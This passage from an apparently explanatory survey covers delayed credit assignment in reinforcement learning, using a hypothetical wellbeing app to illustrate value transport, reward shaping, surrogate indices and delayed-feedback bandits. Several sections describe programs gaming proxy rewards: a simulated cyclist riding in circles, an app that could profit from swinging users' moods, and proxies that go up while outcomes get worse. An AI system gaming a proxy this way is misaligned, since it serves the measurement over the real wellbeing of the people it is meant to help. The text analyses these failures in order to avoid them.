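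The loss also doesn't determine the scale of the contributions. A half-open gate predicts the same reports as a fully open one if every contribution doubles. With a single survey, this doesn't change which suggestion looks best, but the contribution for day 10 might be 0.4 instead of 0.2.

### Carrying value back through memory

Temporal Value Transport (TVT) also skips the intervening time, but it finds the links by watching what the program retrieves from memory. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, built it on a program that stores a compressed record of each step and searches those records when it needs to make a decision or predict a value. If the program strongly recalls step $i$ at a later step $j$, TVT adds the later value prediction to $Y_i$, the learning target for the earlier step:

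$$Y_i = r_i + \gamma V(s_{i+1}) + \alpha V(s_j).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a separate discount applied to each jump, set to 0.9 in one experiment. If the program recalls several steps at once, each receives value in proportion to the attention it gets. TVT excludes very recent steps, which ordinary TD learning already covers.

Hung and colleagues tested TVT on a task in which the program has to find a coloured square in a maze, collect apples for 30 seconds and then choose the matching colour. When each apple was worth five points, the number of apples varied so much that the comparison programs never learned to look for the square, but TVT did. In the Key-to-Door task, TVT reduced the variance of the learning target in the first phase by a factor of nearly 100.

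Memory alone wasn't enough in these experiments. Without TVT, the program could still recall the colour and choose correctly when the researchers showed it the coloured square at the start. It failed only when it had to learn to go and look for the square. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites a similar finding for transformers, the networks behind most language models, which improved long-term memory in controlled tasks but not long-range credit assignment. An app with a complete diary of a user's life would therefore still need a way to work out which entries mattered.

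TVT fits the app less well than synthetic returns do, because it carries back the whole prediction instead of only the part that an event explains. If the program recalled day 10 on the survey day, TVT would send back 5.58 points (0.9 × 6.2) for recipients and 5.40 for everyone else. The difference of 0.18 is close to the true effect, but most of the transported value has nothing to do with day 10. Raposo and colleagues make the same criticism, and add that both moments must fall within the same stretch of training data, which makes very long delays difficult to handle. Hung and colleagues call TVT a heuristic and acknowledge that it learns slowly. TVT can also do harm when the program recalls a step that didn't affect the reward, and on one task with no long delay, the program did slightly worse with TVT than without it.

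Like hindsight credit assignment, both methods can ignore unrelated rewards such as apples, but neither removes the noise in the app's final report.

### Bookmarking steps with a frequency test

Another way to find the important steps is to test which of them changed something. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, splits the state into components and counts how often each component changes after each of two actions. If $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the two rates of change, $n_0$ and $n_1$ the numbers of steps with each action and $\hat{p}$ the overall rate, the test statistic is

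$$z = \frac{|\rho_1 - \rho_0|}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})(1/n_0 + 1/n_1)}}.$$

If $z$ exceeds 4, the program treats the component as under its control. It records the situations in which a controllable component is about to change, and averages the final returns for each action taken in them. It ignores components that change at random, so it can pool episodes that differ only by chance.

Selvakumar compared bookmarking with RUDDER on a version of the watch-repair problem from the RUDDER paper. The program is given one of four watch brands, chooses whether to repair the watch and receives the profit 50 steps later, after random transport costs. Over 20 runs, bookmarking needed a mean of 1,532 episodes to make 95% of decisions correctly, against 3,327 for RUDDER, a statistically significant difference. One bookmarking run took 7,757 episodes, while the other 19 took between 1,196 and 1,221.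 The program identified the role of every component correctly in all 20 runs.

This is good evidence that bookmarking beats RUDDER on this problem, but the comparison didn't include plain Monte Carlo, which might have done equally well. The only decision that matters comes at the start, before any random transport events, so Monte Carlo could use a table of average returns for each brand and action, which would pool the same episodes.

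In the basic app, the test would bookmark every day, because sending a suggestion always changes the record of suggestions. The program would then have to compare mean reports for all 90 days. The test is more useful if the app records whether users see friends every week. If the share who do rises from 40% to 50% on day 10, the expected $z$ with 1,000 users is about 3.2, twice that for the difference in reports. That is still below Selvakumar's threshold of 4, and pooling all 90 days, as his test does, would weaken the signal further. The program would also still need the reports to learn whether the habit improves wellbeing.

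Selvakumar also tried bookmarking on a language-model agent that completes tasks in simulated apps. The frequency test isn't practical there, so the program bookmarked every step in which the agent used a tool to change something. It then gave more credit to the bookmarked steps most similar to the end of the task. At the last training step, the agent succeeded in 22 of 48 attempts (45.8%), compared with 17 of 48 (35.4%) when every step got equal credit. With so few attempts and only one training run of each version, the difference could easily be due to chance.

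## Adding wellbeing proxies without changing the goal (potential-based reward shaping)

The methods so far are ways to learn more from one late report, but an app could also measure things that change sooner. A watch can record sleep, and a daily question can record mood or time spent with friends. These measurements are proxies, which are earlier and more frequent signs of long-term wellbeing. If a good suggestion improves someone's mood within a day, the app gets feedback after one day instead of 80.

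Proxies are risky as goals. An app rewarded for good moods would learn to avoid suggestions that are unpleasant at first, such as seeing the dentist or making an overdue apology. Rewarding progress can also teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with extra reward for getting closer. It learned to ride in circles, because it gained reward on the way towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back. Similarly, an app that earned a point whenever a user's mood rose, and lost nothing when it fell, could collect points by making moods swing.

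Potential-based reward shaping avoids this by subtracting as much reward when the proxy falls as it adds when the proxy rises by the same amount. Long-term wellbeing remains the goal, and the proxy only affects how the program learns to reach it.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. When the program moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

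$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the app, the potential could be the user's latest mood rating from 0 to 10. The theorem states that the extra reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential. To see why, add up the extra rewards over 90 days, discounting each one in the usual way:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{90} \gamma^{t-1}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{90}\,\Phi(s_{91}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

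Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero after the final report (state $s_{91}$), only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. $\Phi(s_1)$ is the user's mood before the app did anything, so no policy can influence it.

Suppose three users start with a mood of 6 and $\gamma = 1$. One user's mood rises by 1 on day 10 and falls back on day 40, another's rises and stays up, and the third's never changes. They generate these extra rewards:

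| | Rises, then falls back | Rises and stays up | Never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Day 40 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the day-90 report | −6 | −7 | −6 |
| Total | −6 | −6 | −6 |

Even a lasting improvement in mood earns nothing overall. If it did the user good, that has to show up in her report.

The same cancellation occurs from any later state, so shaping lowers the value of every action in a state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and leaves advantages unchanged.

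Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping and rescaling are the only changes to the reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the developer knows nothing more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing every transformation that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. But a developer who doesn't yet know which suggestions work would have trouble using these additional transformations.

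The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the goal as the developer has written it, including the discount factor, so shaping can't restore a delayed effect that discounting has shrunk. Discounting also distorts the extra rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a rise in mood from 6 to 6.5 would produce an extra reward of 0.9 × 6.5 − 6 = −0.15, so a real improvement would be penalized at first.

### When the terms fail to cancel

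The guarantee depends on a few conditions that are easy to break by accident.

Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that the potential must be zero in every terminal state. If the app instead set the terminal potential to the user's final mood, the total extra reward would be her final mood minus her initial mood. A policy with a mean report of 6.0 that raised final mood by a point would then score higher than a policy with a mean report of 6.2 that left mood unchanged.

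Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential can change over time, as long as the program later subtracts the same number it added. Suppose a developer rescales the mood question on day 50, so that a mood that counted as 6 now counts as 8. The program must add the extra 2 points on day 50 and subtract all 8 at the end. If it doesn't add the 2 points, the terms no longer cancel.

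The program's state must also include the variables that determine the potential. If the program rewards a rise in mood but leaves mood out of the state, one-step TD learning credits the suggestion with the rise. When the shaping term later subtracts that reward, it lowers the estimated value for all users in that state, whatever their mood. The program therefore learns to favor suggestions that raise mood, whether or not they serve the original goal.

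Cutting trajectories short is probably the most likely mistake in practice. Suppose a developer trains the app on seven-day windows to avoid waiting 90 days, and adds up the rewards in each window. The total for the window that starts on day 10 is $\Phi(s_{17}) - \Phi(s_{10})$, the change in mood over the week. The final report appears only in the last window, so in every other window the app is rewarded only for the proxy. If mood falls back on day 40, the penalty falls in a later window and counts against whatever the app sent that week.

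Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the potential must also be zero when training cuts an episode short. That removes the incentive to pursue mood, but it leaves each early window with a total of $-\Phi(s_{10})$, which contains no information about the suggestions. The better solution is to end the window with an estimate of the value of the last state. In the shaped problem this value is $V(s_{17}) - \Phi(s_{17})$, so the window's total becomes

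$$\Phi(s_{17}) - \Phi(s_{10}) + V(s_{17}) - \Phi(s_{17}) = V(s_{17}) - \Phi(s_{10}).$$

Later mood again cancels out, and the credit depends on the forecast of the final report. Short windows are therefore safe only if the app can forecast that report well, which TD learning also requires.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two programs that learn action values. One starts from $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the shaping rewards in addition to the ordinary rewards, while the other starts from $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and receives only the ordinary rewards. Given the same experience, both programs make the same updates.

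The proof is by induction. Suppose the two tables have changed by the same amount so far, $\Delta Q(s,a)$. In Q-learning, the next error for both programs is

$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q_0(s',a') + \Delta Q(s',a')\big] - Q_0(s,a) - \Delta Q(s,a).$$

One program gets the two potentials from the shaping reward, and the other gets them from its starting values. The error is the same, so both programs make the same next change. Their tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is equal for all actions in a state, so any rule that depends only on differences between action values makes the same choices with either table. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to other TD methods and to eligibility traces. If the values are in a table, he recommends setting the starting values instead of changing the rewards.

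So a proxy works as a first guess about the final outcome, and later reports can correct that guess. A bad guess does no permanent harm if the program keeps trying every action and receives enough reports, but in the app it may never receive enough.

For example, suppose the day-10 suggestion is to take a demanding evening course, which lowers mood from 6 to 5 until day 90 but raises the mean report from 6.0 to 6.2. With mood as the potential, the program starts out as if recipients would report 5 and everyone else 6. Even without any noise in the reports, the table-based TD program from earlier, with a learning rate of 0.1, would need about 890 recipients before its estimate for sending exceeded its estimate for withholding. That means about 1,800 users if the app keeps flipping a fair coin. If the app instead follows its current estimates and chooses at random only 5% of the time, one user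 in 40 receives the suggestion, and the correction takes about 36,000 users.

Replay would shorten the wait, but only about 25 of 1,000 users would receive the better suggestion, and their mean report would have a standard error of 0.4, twice the size of the effect. The app would still withhold the better suggestion from almost everyone, even though the theorem would hold.

A potential can also discourage exploration by setting the starting values of all actions too low, even if it ranks the states correctly. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that a program with pessimistic starting values may take exponential time to reach a goal for the first time. Optimistic values reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments, because each disappointing action makes the untried ones look better.

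Even a good proxy does not make the final score less noisy. With $\gamma = 1$, the shaped return from day 10 onward is the report minus the user's mood just before the day-10 decision, so for a Monte Carlo method the potential is only a baseline. If mood at that point explained a quarter of the variance in reports, and the developer scaled the potential to match, the standard error for 1,000 users would fall from 0.13 to 0.11. Mood on day 60 might predict the report much better, but it cancels out of the shaped return.

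Recording a proxy, such as the habit of seeing friends, can still reduce how much data the program needs if the program includes the proxy in the state, but this doesn't require shaping.

### Recent ways to choose the potential

Much recent work tries to speed up learning within the limits of the theorem. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show how strongly the result depends on the program's starting values. In a 25-by-25 grid, they used the optimal state values as the potential, which should be the best guidance possible. The program still failed to converge within 100,000 steps when all its action values started at 1 or at −1.

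Their remedy is to shift the potential of every non-terminal state by $b/(\gamma - 1)$, which adds $b$ to the reward for every step that does not end the episode. They set

$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}} - r_\infty,$$

where $Q_{\text{init}}$ is the starting action value and $r_\infty$ is the usual reward per step. With this shift, moves to a better state raise the estimate for the chosen action, and moves to a worse one lower it (very small differences can still go the wrong way). When the only reward came at the goal, the program learned the best route within 250,000 steps for each of three starting values, but only with the matching shift.

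The shift caused problems when the program instead lost a point per step and training cut episodes off after 250 steps. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and starting values of zero, the shift lowers every non-terminal potential by 20, which adds 20 points to the reward for ending an episode anywhere. Some runs learned the route quickly, while others kept returning to the place where training had cut off an earlier episode. The wellbeing app doesn't need this method if $\gamma = 1$, because the right side of the formula is zero when no rewards come before the report.

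*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the program's own current value estimate, multiplied by a constant $\eta$, as the potential. In tests on 40 Atari games with DQN, a standard version of Q-learning for neural networks, the method improved scores by more than 10% in 21 games and made them worse in 6. It raised the median score from 45% to 60% of the human level.

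These figures are probably too favourable, at least for individual games, because the researchers tried six nonzero values of $\eta$ and reported the best one for each game. The value that worked best overall was about 2, but their convergence proof covers only values below $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, which is 0.005 for the discount factor they used. They also prove that in simple TD learning the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by $1 + \eta$ and dividing the rewards by the same number, so some of the gain may come from larger updates. The method adds no new measurements, so it would give the app no information about a user beyond what is already in her record.

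*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies bonuses for exploring unfamiliar situations. An earlier method preserves the best policy by giving the program bonuses throughout an episode and subtracting them all at the end. With discounting, the amount subtracted must grow to make up for the delay. In the app, a bonus of 1 point on day 1 would require subtracting about 12,000 points on day 90 if $\gamma = 0.9$. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very rare rewards, a program trained with this method never scored.

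Forbes and colleagues' method, ADOPS, keeps separate estimates for the real reward and the bonus. It changes the bonus only when the bonus would make an inferior action look better than the current policy, or a good action look worse. The best version of ADOPS beat the ordinary exploration bonus over 20 runs each (p = 0.038), and all three versions beat a method that gradually removes the bonus. However, ADOPS depends on correct estimates of which actions are better for the real reward. With 1,000 users and noisy reports, an app's estimate for day 10 could easily have the wrong sign, and ADOPS would then adjust the bonus to favor the wrong action.

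A model with general knowledge could also supply the potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave a vision-language model pairs of images from simulated robot tasks and asked which image was closer to the goal. They trained a network on its answers, scaled the network's output to between 0 and 0.9, and used it as the potential, which they set to zero in terminal states.

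The model's answers were often wrong. On four tabletop tasks, it chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, and its accuracy ranged from 48% to 59%. Always choosing the same position would have given 49.5%. On three kitchen tasks, accuracy was between 60% and 75%. Shaping still sped up learning compared with the sparse reward alone, though only slightly on the two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance. Adding a learned reward directly, without the potential-based form, interfered with learning on three of the five main tasks.

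In a separate test, the researchers replaced the model with a labeller whose accuracy they could control. Even when every label was wrong, the program eventually learned to open the door. This is good evidence that the theorem is useful in practice, but unlike the app, the robot received a clear reward of 1 per step once it opened the door, and it could try again thousands of times. A language model could similarly compare two weeks of a user's diary and judge which looked better, but one noisy report after 90 days would do much less to correct its mistakes.

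### MICA and emotional support conversations

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies ideas from shaping to language models that offer emotional support. This system is closer to a wellbeing app than the robots and games are, because an early reply may affect how the user feels many turns later.

Training takes place in an environment based on EMPA, a test of empathy in conversation. One language model plays a user in distress, and another judges each reply on three dimensions: understanding the user's situation (cognitive empathy), responding to her feelings (affective) and helping her to act (proactive). The user's unmet needs form a point $(x, y, z)$, and the origin means that the conversation has met all of them. After each reply, the judge's scores move the point. The reward is the resulting fall in distance from the origin:

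$$r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t, \qquad \phi_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}.$$

For example, suppose the user starts at (−4, −4, −2), which is 6 units from the origin. A reply that scores 1 on each dimension moves her to (−3, −3, −1), which is 4.36 units away, so the reward is the reduction in distance, 1.64. Rewarding the change in distance worked better than rewarding the distance itself. On an 8-billion-parameter model trained with group-level normalisation (explained below), rewarding the change raised the average EMPA score from 13.3 to 38.5, while rewarding the distance raised it to 18.2.

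To assign credit, MICA runs four conversations from the same starting point and calculates two advantages for each reply. The turn-level advantage compares the discounted sum of rewards from that reply onward with the sums at the same turn in the other conversations. The group-level advantage compares the reply's immediate reward with those of all replies in the four conversations. MICA normalises both by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then averages them to get the final advantage. This method doesn't require replies given in identical situations, which hardly ever occur because the conversations diverge from the first turn.

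The turn-level comparison has a weakness. Suppose two conversations both end at the origin, but before turn 10 one is at distance 1 and the other at distance 5. Ignoring discounting, their remaining returns are 1 and 5, so the comparison favours the later replies in the second conversation only because it had been going worse and had more left to gain. The group-level half doesn't use these returns, but it can still favour replies made when there is more distance to close.

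Zhang and colleagues compared MICA with GRPO, which based its credit on the sum of each conversation's rewards. They also tested a version of REINFORCE++, another policy-gradient method, that used the separate reward for each reply. The table shows average EMPA scores over three runs, with the number of test cases passed out of 30 in brackets:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | REINFORCE++ with a reward per reply | MICA |
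|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 15.7 (0) | 28.2 (1.3) | 50.3 (5.7) | 58.2 (8.7) |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.3 (0) | 33.7 (4.7) | 36.9 (5.3) | 41.5 (8.3) |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 53.5 (12.0) | 56.8 (11.7) | 62.8 (16.3) | 68.4 (20.0) |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 68.9 (19.0) | 73.6 (21.0) | 78.3 (23.3) | 84.2 (26.3) |

MICA scored 8 to 30 points higher than GRPO. Part of that gain comes from using a separate reward for each reply, since MICA's lead over REINFORCE++ was only 5 to 8 points. MICA also beat GRPO by 1 to 3 points on two other tests of emotional intelligence, EmoBench and EQ-Bench. The results are consistent across models and suggest that finer credit helps a language model score higher with this judge.

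They don't show that it helps people, because no people took part. Language models played the users and judged the replies both in training and in the EMPA test. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the training judge with either of two others changed EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points, but agreement between language models is not evidence that users would agree. The judge also distinguished little between replies in the one conversation that the paper prints in full, about learning to park, where it gave 11 of the 12 replies a score of 1 on every dimension. The researchers name the need for feedback after every turn as a key limitation.

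MICA was inspired by the shaping theorem, but it uses the change in the proxy as the whole reward, whereas shaping adds that change to a separate reward for the real outcome. Without discounting, a conversation's total reward is the initial distance minus the final distance, so the program learns to improve the judge's score as much as possible. If that score missed something that mattered to a user's wellbeing months later, nothing in the training would correct it. Gains and later losses also don't fully cancel, because MICA discounts later rewards by 0.95 per turn without including that factor in the potential. An improvement of 1 unit that disappears ten turns later still earns a net reward of 0.4.

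A developer could restore the guarantee by asking real users about their wellbeing some weeks later, using their answers as the main reward, and setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode. The judge's scores would then affect only the speed of learning, but the app would again depend on late, noisy reports.

### Incentives for human decisions

The theorem can also help people to learn or plan, because a person faces the same difficulty when the benefits of an action come late. In *Cognitive Prostheses for Goal Achievement* (2019), Falk Lieder and colleagues used it to design points that make the best long-term choice attractive immediately. The potential is the optimal value of each state, $V^*$, so the immediate reward plus the points equals

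$$r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

On average, this is zero for the best action and negative for any other, so someone who looks only one step ahead will choose correctly.

Suppose writing an essay takes 2 units of effort today and brings a benefit of 10 on Friday, while watching videos brings a benefit of 1 today but means missing the deadline. The best plan is to write the essay, which is worth 8 overall, so the starting state is worth 8. Shaping adds points equal to the change in the state's value. Writing the essay leads to a state worth 10, so it gains 2 points, which offset the effort. Watching videos leads to a state worth 0, so it loses 8 points, for a net result of −7. On Friday, the writer gets her benefit and loses 10 points. Both choices therefore end with a total of −8 points, so the points change when the consequences are felt but not which plan is better.

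Lieder and colleagues reported four increasingly realistic experiments in which such incentives helped people make better decisions faster, procrastinate less and finish work on time. These results are encouraging because people may respond to points in ways the theorem doesn't cover. For instance, someone who enjoys collecting points for their own sake has a different goal from the one the designer assumed.

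The method requires the value of each state in advance, which is feasible for a to-do list with known deadlines and rewards. For the wellbeing app, calculating the right points for day 10 would require knowing that the suggestion adds 0.2 to a report 80 days later. The app could use shaping to pass that knowledge on to a user, but it would first have to learn it from the reports.

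## Replacing the late outcome with an earlier one (surrogate rewards)

With shaping, the app still has to wait for the late report. Many developers of real systems avoid the wait by optimising something they can measure sooner. This surrogate reward may be a single proxy, such as mood after a week, or a prediction of the late outcome that combines several proxies.

Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, give practical reasons for a short horizon. Their algorithm decides when HeartSteps, a phone app, should suggest physical activity. A health app makes few decisions per person by the standards of reinforcement learning, its sensors are noisy and miss much of the person's situation, and people lose interest quickly. A discount factor close to 1 makes learning even harder, because estimates of distant rewards vary more and take longer to learn. But an algorithm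 that considered only immediate rewards would probably send too many suggestions, since each one tends to help at first and become a burden later.

Liao and colleagues therefore learn from the immediate reward and add a simple correction for delayed effects. HeartSteps makes five decisions a day and counts steps for half an hour after each, so a 90-day trial yields up to 450 rewards per person, compared with one for the wellbeing app.

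### The surrogate index

A developer who cares about the late outcome can choose the proxies, and the weight on each, by how well they predict it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method that uses two sets of data. In the experimental data, researchers know who received the treatment and have the early measurements, but the late outcome hasn't arrived yet. In the older, observational data, they have the early measurements and the late outcome, but needn't know who received what. The surrogate index is the late outcome $Y$ that the older data predict for someone with early measurements $s$ and background characteristics $x$:

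$$\mu(s, x) = E[Y \mid S = s, X = x].$$

The researchers calculate this prediction for everyone in the experiment and compare the averages for treated and untreated people. If the prediction is a weighted sum of the early measurements, the estimated late effect is the same weighted sum of the treatment's effects on those measurements.

Take the variation on the app in which the day-10 suggestion raises the share of users who see friends every week from 40% to 50%. Suppose this habit is visible by day 20, and that earlier users with the habit reported 2 points more on day 90 than those without it. The estimated effect of the suggestion on the day-90 report is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points. This estimate is as precise as the one from TD learning, but is available 70 days sooner.

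The method rests on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** nothing that affects the outcomes also affects who gets the treatment, after allowing for background characteristics. The app's coin flips guarantee this.
- **Surrogacy:** among people with the same early measurements and background, the treatment carries no further information about the late outcome.
- **Comparability:** people with the same early measurements and background have the same distribution of late outcomes in both sets of data.

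Surrogacy fails if the suggestion affects the report other than through the early measurements. Athey and colleagues show that the resulting error is the average direct effect multiplied by a factor that is small only when the early measurements predict almost perfectly who received the treatment. In the app they predict it poorly, so the factor is about 0.99 and the index would miss nearly all of any direct effect. If the developer knew only that the direct effect was between −0.3 and 0.3 points, the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5, no matter how many users the app had.

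Surrogacy also fails if something unrecorded affects both the habit and the report. Suppose half of the 2-point gap between earlier users exists because healthy people see their friends more and report higher satisfaction. The habit then adds only 1 point, so the suggestion adds 0.1, but the index still gives 0.2. Randomising the suggestion doesn't remove this error, because nobody randomised the habit. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes an alternative for cases with such unobserved confounding.

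Athey and colleagues prove that the data in this two-sample design cannot test the three assumptions, so they looked for a case in which the late outcomes were already known. In Riverside, California, the research organisation MDRC had randomly assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to a job-training programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues hid the late outcomes and tried to recover this number from early data, using 13,725 people at three other sites to learn the predictions:

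| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far | Surrogate index (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 (0.3) |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 (0.6) |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 (0.7) |

With six quarters of data, the index was almost exactly right, while the early effect alone was nearly double the true long-term effect because the programme's benefits faded. With only one quarter, the index was far too low, and its standard error did not reflect this error.

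The test was easier than predicting a wellbeing report, though, because part of the outcome was already known. The outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, and the first six contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points. A wellbeing report on day 90 has to be predicted in full, because a mood rating from day 20 is not part of it.

An index can also guide decisions about whom to treat. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies for a business that wanted to raise revenue over 18 months. Treatment effects estimated from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from those estimated from actual 18-month revenue. The index was a better target here than early revenue, since policies that directly optimised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the business's existing practice.

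### When the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

In the surrogate paradox, an action improves a proxy that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome itself worse. Suppose the app uses mood on day 30 as its only proxy. Among earlier users, each extra point of mood was associated with a final report half a point higher, and assume that mood caused all of this difference. A new suggestion, to spend the evening with a favourite television series, raises mood by 0.6 points but also takes up evenings that some users would have spent with friends.

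| | Without the suggestion | With the suggestion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood on day 30 | 6.0 | 6.6 | +0.6 |
| Report predicted from mood | 6.0 | 6.3 | +0.3 |
| Users who see friends every week | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Actual mean report on day 90 | 6.0 | 5.9 | −0.1 |

The better mood adds 0.3 points to the report, but the loss of the habit takes away 0.4. An app that optimised the predicted report would send this suggestion to everybody, and more data on mood would only make its prediction more certain. With shaping, the app could eventually use the final reports to correct the mistake.

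Adding the habit to the index would fix this example. Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates for this reason, and give an example from advertising. Among people who saw informative advertisements, those who clicked were probably more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement produces clicks without any interest in the product, so an index based on clicks would overrate it. Measuring time spent on the seller's website as well would reveal some of this error. But a developer can only add side effects that somebody has thought of and measured.

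Optimisation makes the problem worse, because a program that searches for actions with high predicted outcomes will also find actions whose predicted outcomes are too high. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a workshop on experiments at online platforms. If people who are active after 7 days also tend to be active after 60, a team could raise 7-day activity by sending a notification every seventh day. Activity after 7 days would then no longer be a useful predictor of activity after 60.

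### Impatient Bandits

A surrogate index treats the prediction as final. Another approach is to act on early measurements when no others are available, then correct the forecast as later ones arrive. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) presents such a method, developed for podcast recommendations at Spotify. A bandit is a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the reward that follows each choice. Here the options are new podcast shows, and the reward is the number of days a listener returns to the show in the 59 days after first hearing it.

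Each listener produces a record $z$ of 59 ones and zeros, and the program wants to know a show's average record. Its prior belief, learned from older shows, is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how average records differ between shows. A second matrix, $V$, describes how listeners to the same show differ. After the first $\ell$ days of one listener's record, the Bayesian filter changes the mean to

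$$m' = m + \Sigma_{\cdot,1:\ell}\,\big(\Sigma_{1:\ell,1:\ell} + V_{1:\ell,1:\ell}\big)^{-1}\big(z_{1:\ell} - m_{1:\ell}\big).$$

The last bracket is the difference between the observed and predicted values so far. The matrices convert this difference into a revision for all 59 days, including those that haven't happened yet. The same formula handles partial and complete records, with $\ell = 59$ for a complete one. The filter also reduces the uncertainty around the mean, and the sum of the 59 daily means is the expected reward.

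In the wellbeing app, the options would be different kinds of suggestion. Suppose their true effects on early mood and on the final report both have a standard deviation of 0.2 around zero, with a correlation of 0.8. If a new suggestion seems to raise early mood by 0.3 over a known average among 100 recipients, the filter halves this estimate, because the noise in a mean of 100 ratings is as large as the variation between suggestions. It then multiplies the result by 0.8, because an effect on early mood only partly carries over to the final report. The forecast effect on the final report is +0.12, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The final reports arrive 80 days later and can still overturn this forecast.

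To choose a show, the program draws one possible mean reward for each show from its current probability distribution and picks the show with the highest draw. With this rule, called Thompson sampling, the program keeps trying shows that might turn out to be good and gradually drops the rest.

McDonald and colleagues trained the filter on 200 shows from late 2021 and tested it on 200 from early 2022, using 8.77 million listener records in all. Eight days of data accounted for half of the variance between shows, and a month for 95%. They then measured regret, the shortfall compared with always recommending the best show, in 180-day simulations. A program that waited for full rewards did badly for the first 60 days. A program that used only whether the listener came back on the second day performed about as well as the filter for about a month, but then stopped improving because it had settled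 on the wrong shows. The filter's performance was closer to that of a hypothetical program given all 59 days of data immediately than to that of either of these programs.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) extends this work and proves an upper limit on each day's expected regret. It equals the limit for a program that waits for full rewards, multiplied by $e^{-\text{VoPF}}$, plus a small rounding error. VoPF, the value of progressive feedback, is the amount of information that partial records add about an option's true mean reward. With one early measurement, no final outcomes yet and enough users to make noise negligible, the multiplier is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between an option's early and late averages. A correlation of 0.8 lowers the limit by 40%, while 0.3 lowers it by only 5%.

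For wellbeing, it would be easy to overestimate this correlation, because it has to hold across suggestions rather than across people. Contented people may rate both their mood and their life satisfaction highly, but that isn't evidence that a suggestion that improves mood will also improve satisfaction later.

The method also depends heavily on its prior. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned prior with an uninformative one, the filter did only about as well as waiting for full rewards. A wellbeing app would therefore need complete 90-day records for many earlier suggestions before it could judge a new one early. Spotify had 200 past shows, and the median show in the data had about 5,800 listener records.

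Spotify also tested the filter in a two-month experiment on its live service, with hundreds of millions of users. For recently released shows, each recommendation led to over 50% more days of listening in the following 60 days. Across all shows, the increase was 7%, with slightly fewer first listens. This is strong evidence that early data improved the forecasts, although the comparison system was easy to improve on because it gave the same default score to all shows too new for 60-day data. The experiment didn't test the bandit, because the live version ranked shows by their expected reward without deliberate exploration.

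Podcast listening has the same advantage as the employment data, since the reward is the sum of the daily records. But it measures engagement, and a listener who returns to a show on 30 days may be enjoying it or may be avoiding something else.

### How HeartSteps and Oralytics account for burden

HeartSteps and Oralytics, an app that encourages toothbrushing, use rewards that arrive soon after each decision, and their designers add the delayed effects by hand.

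In the second HeartSteps trial, which Liao and colleagues describe, the participants had mildly raised blood pressure. The reward is the logarithm of the step count in the half hour after each decision. To track the burden of notifications, the algorithm keeps a number called the dosage:

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + 1 \text{ if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision time, and } 0.95\,X_t \text{ if not.}$$

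The dosage works like an eligibility trace for notifications. It approaches 20 if the app sends a suggestion every time, and halves in just under three days if the app stops. The evidence for it came from an earlier trial with 37 adults, in which, after many recent suggestions, another suggestion had less effect and later step counts were lower.

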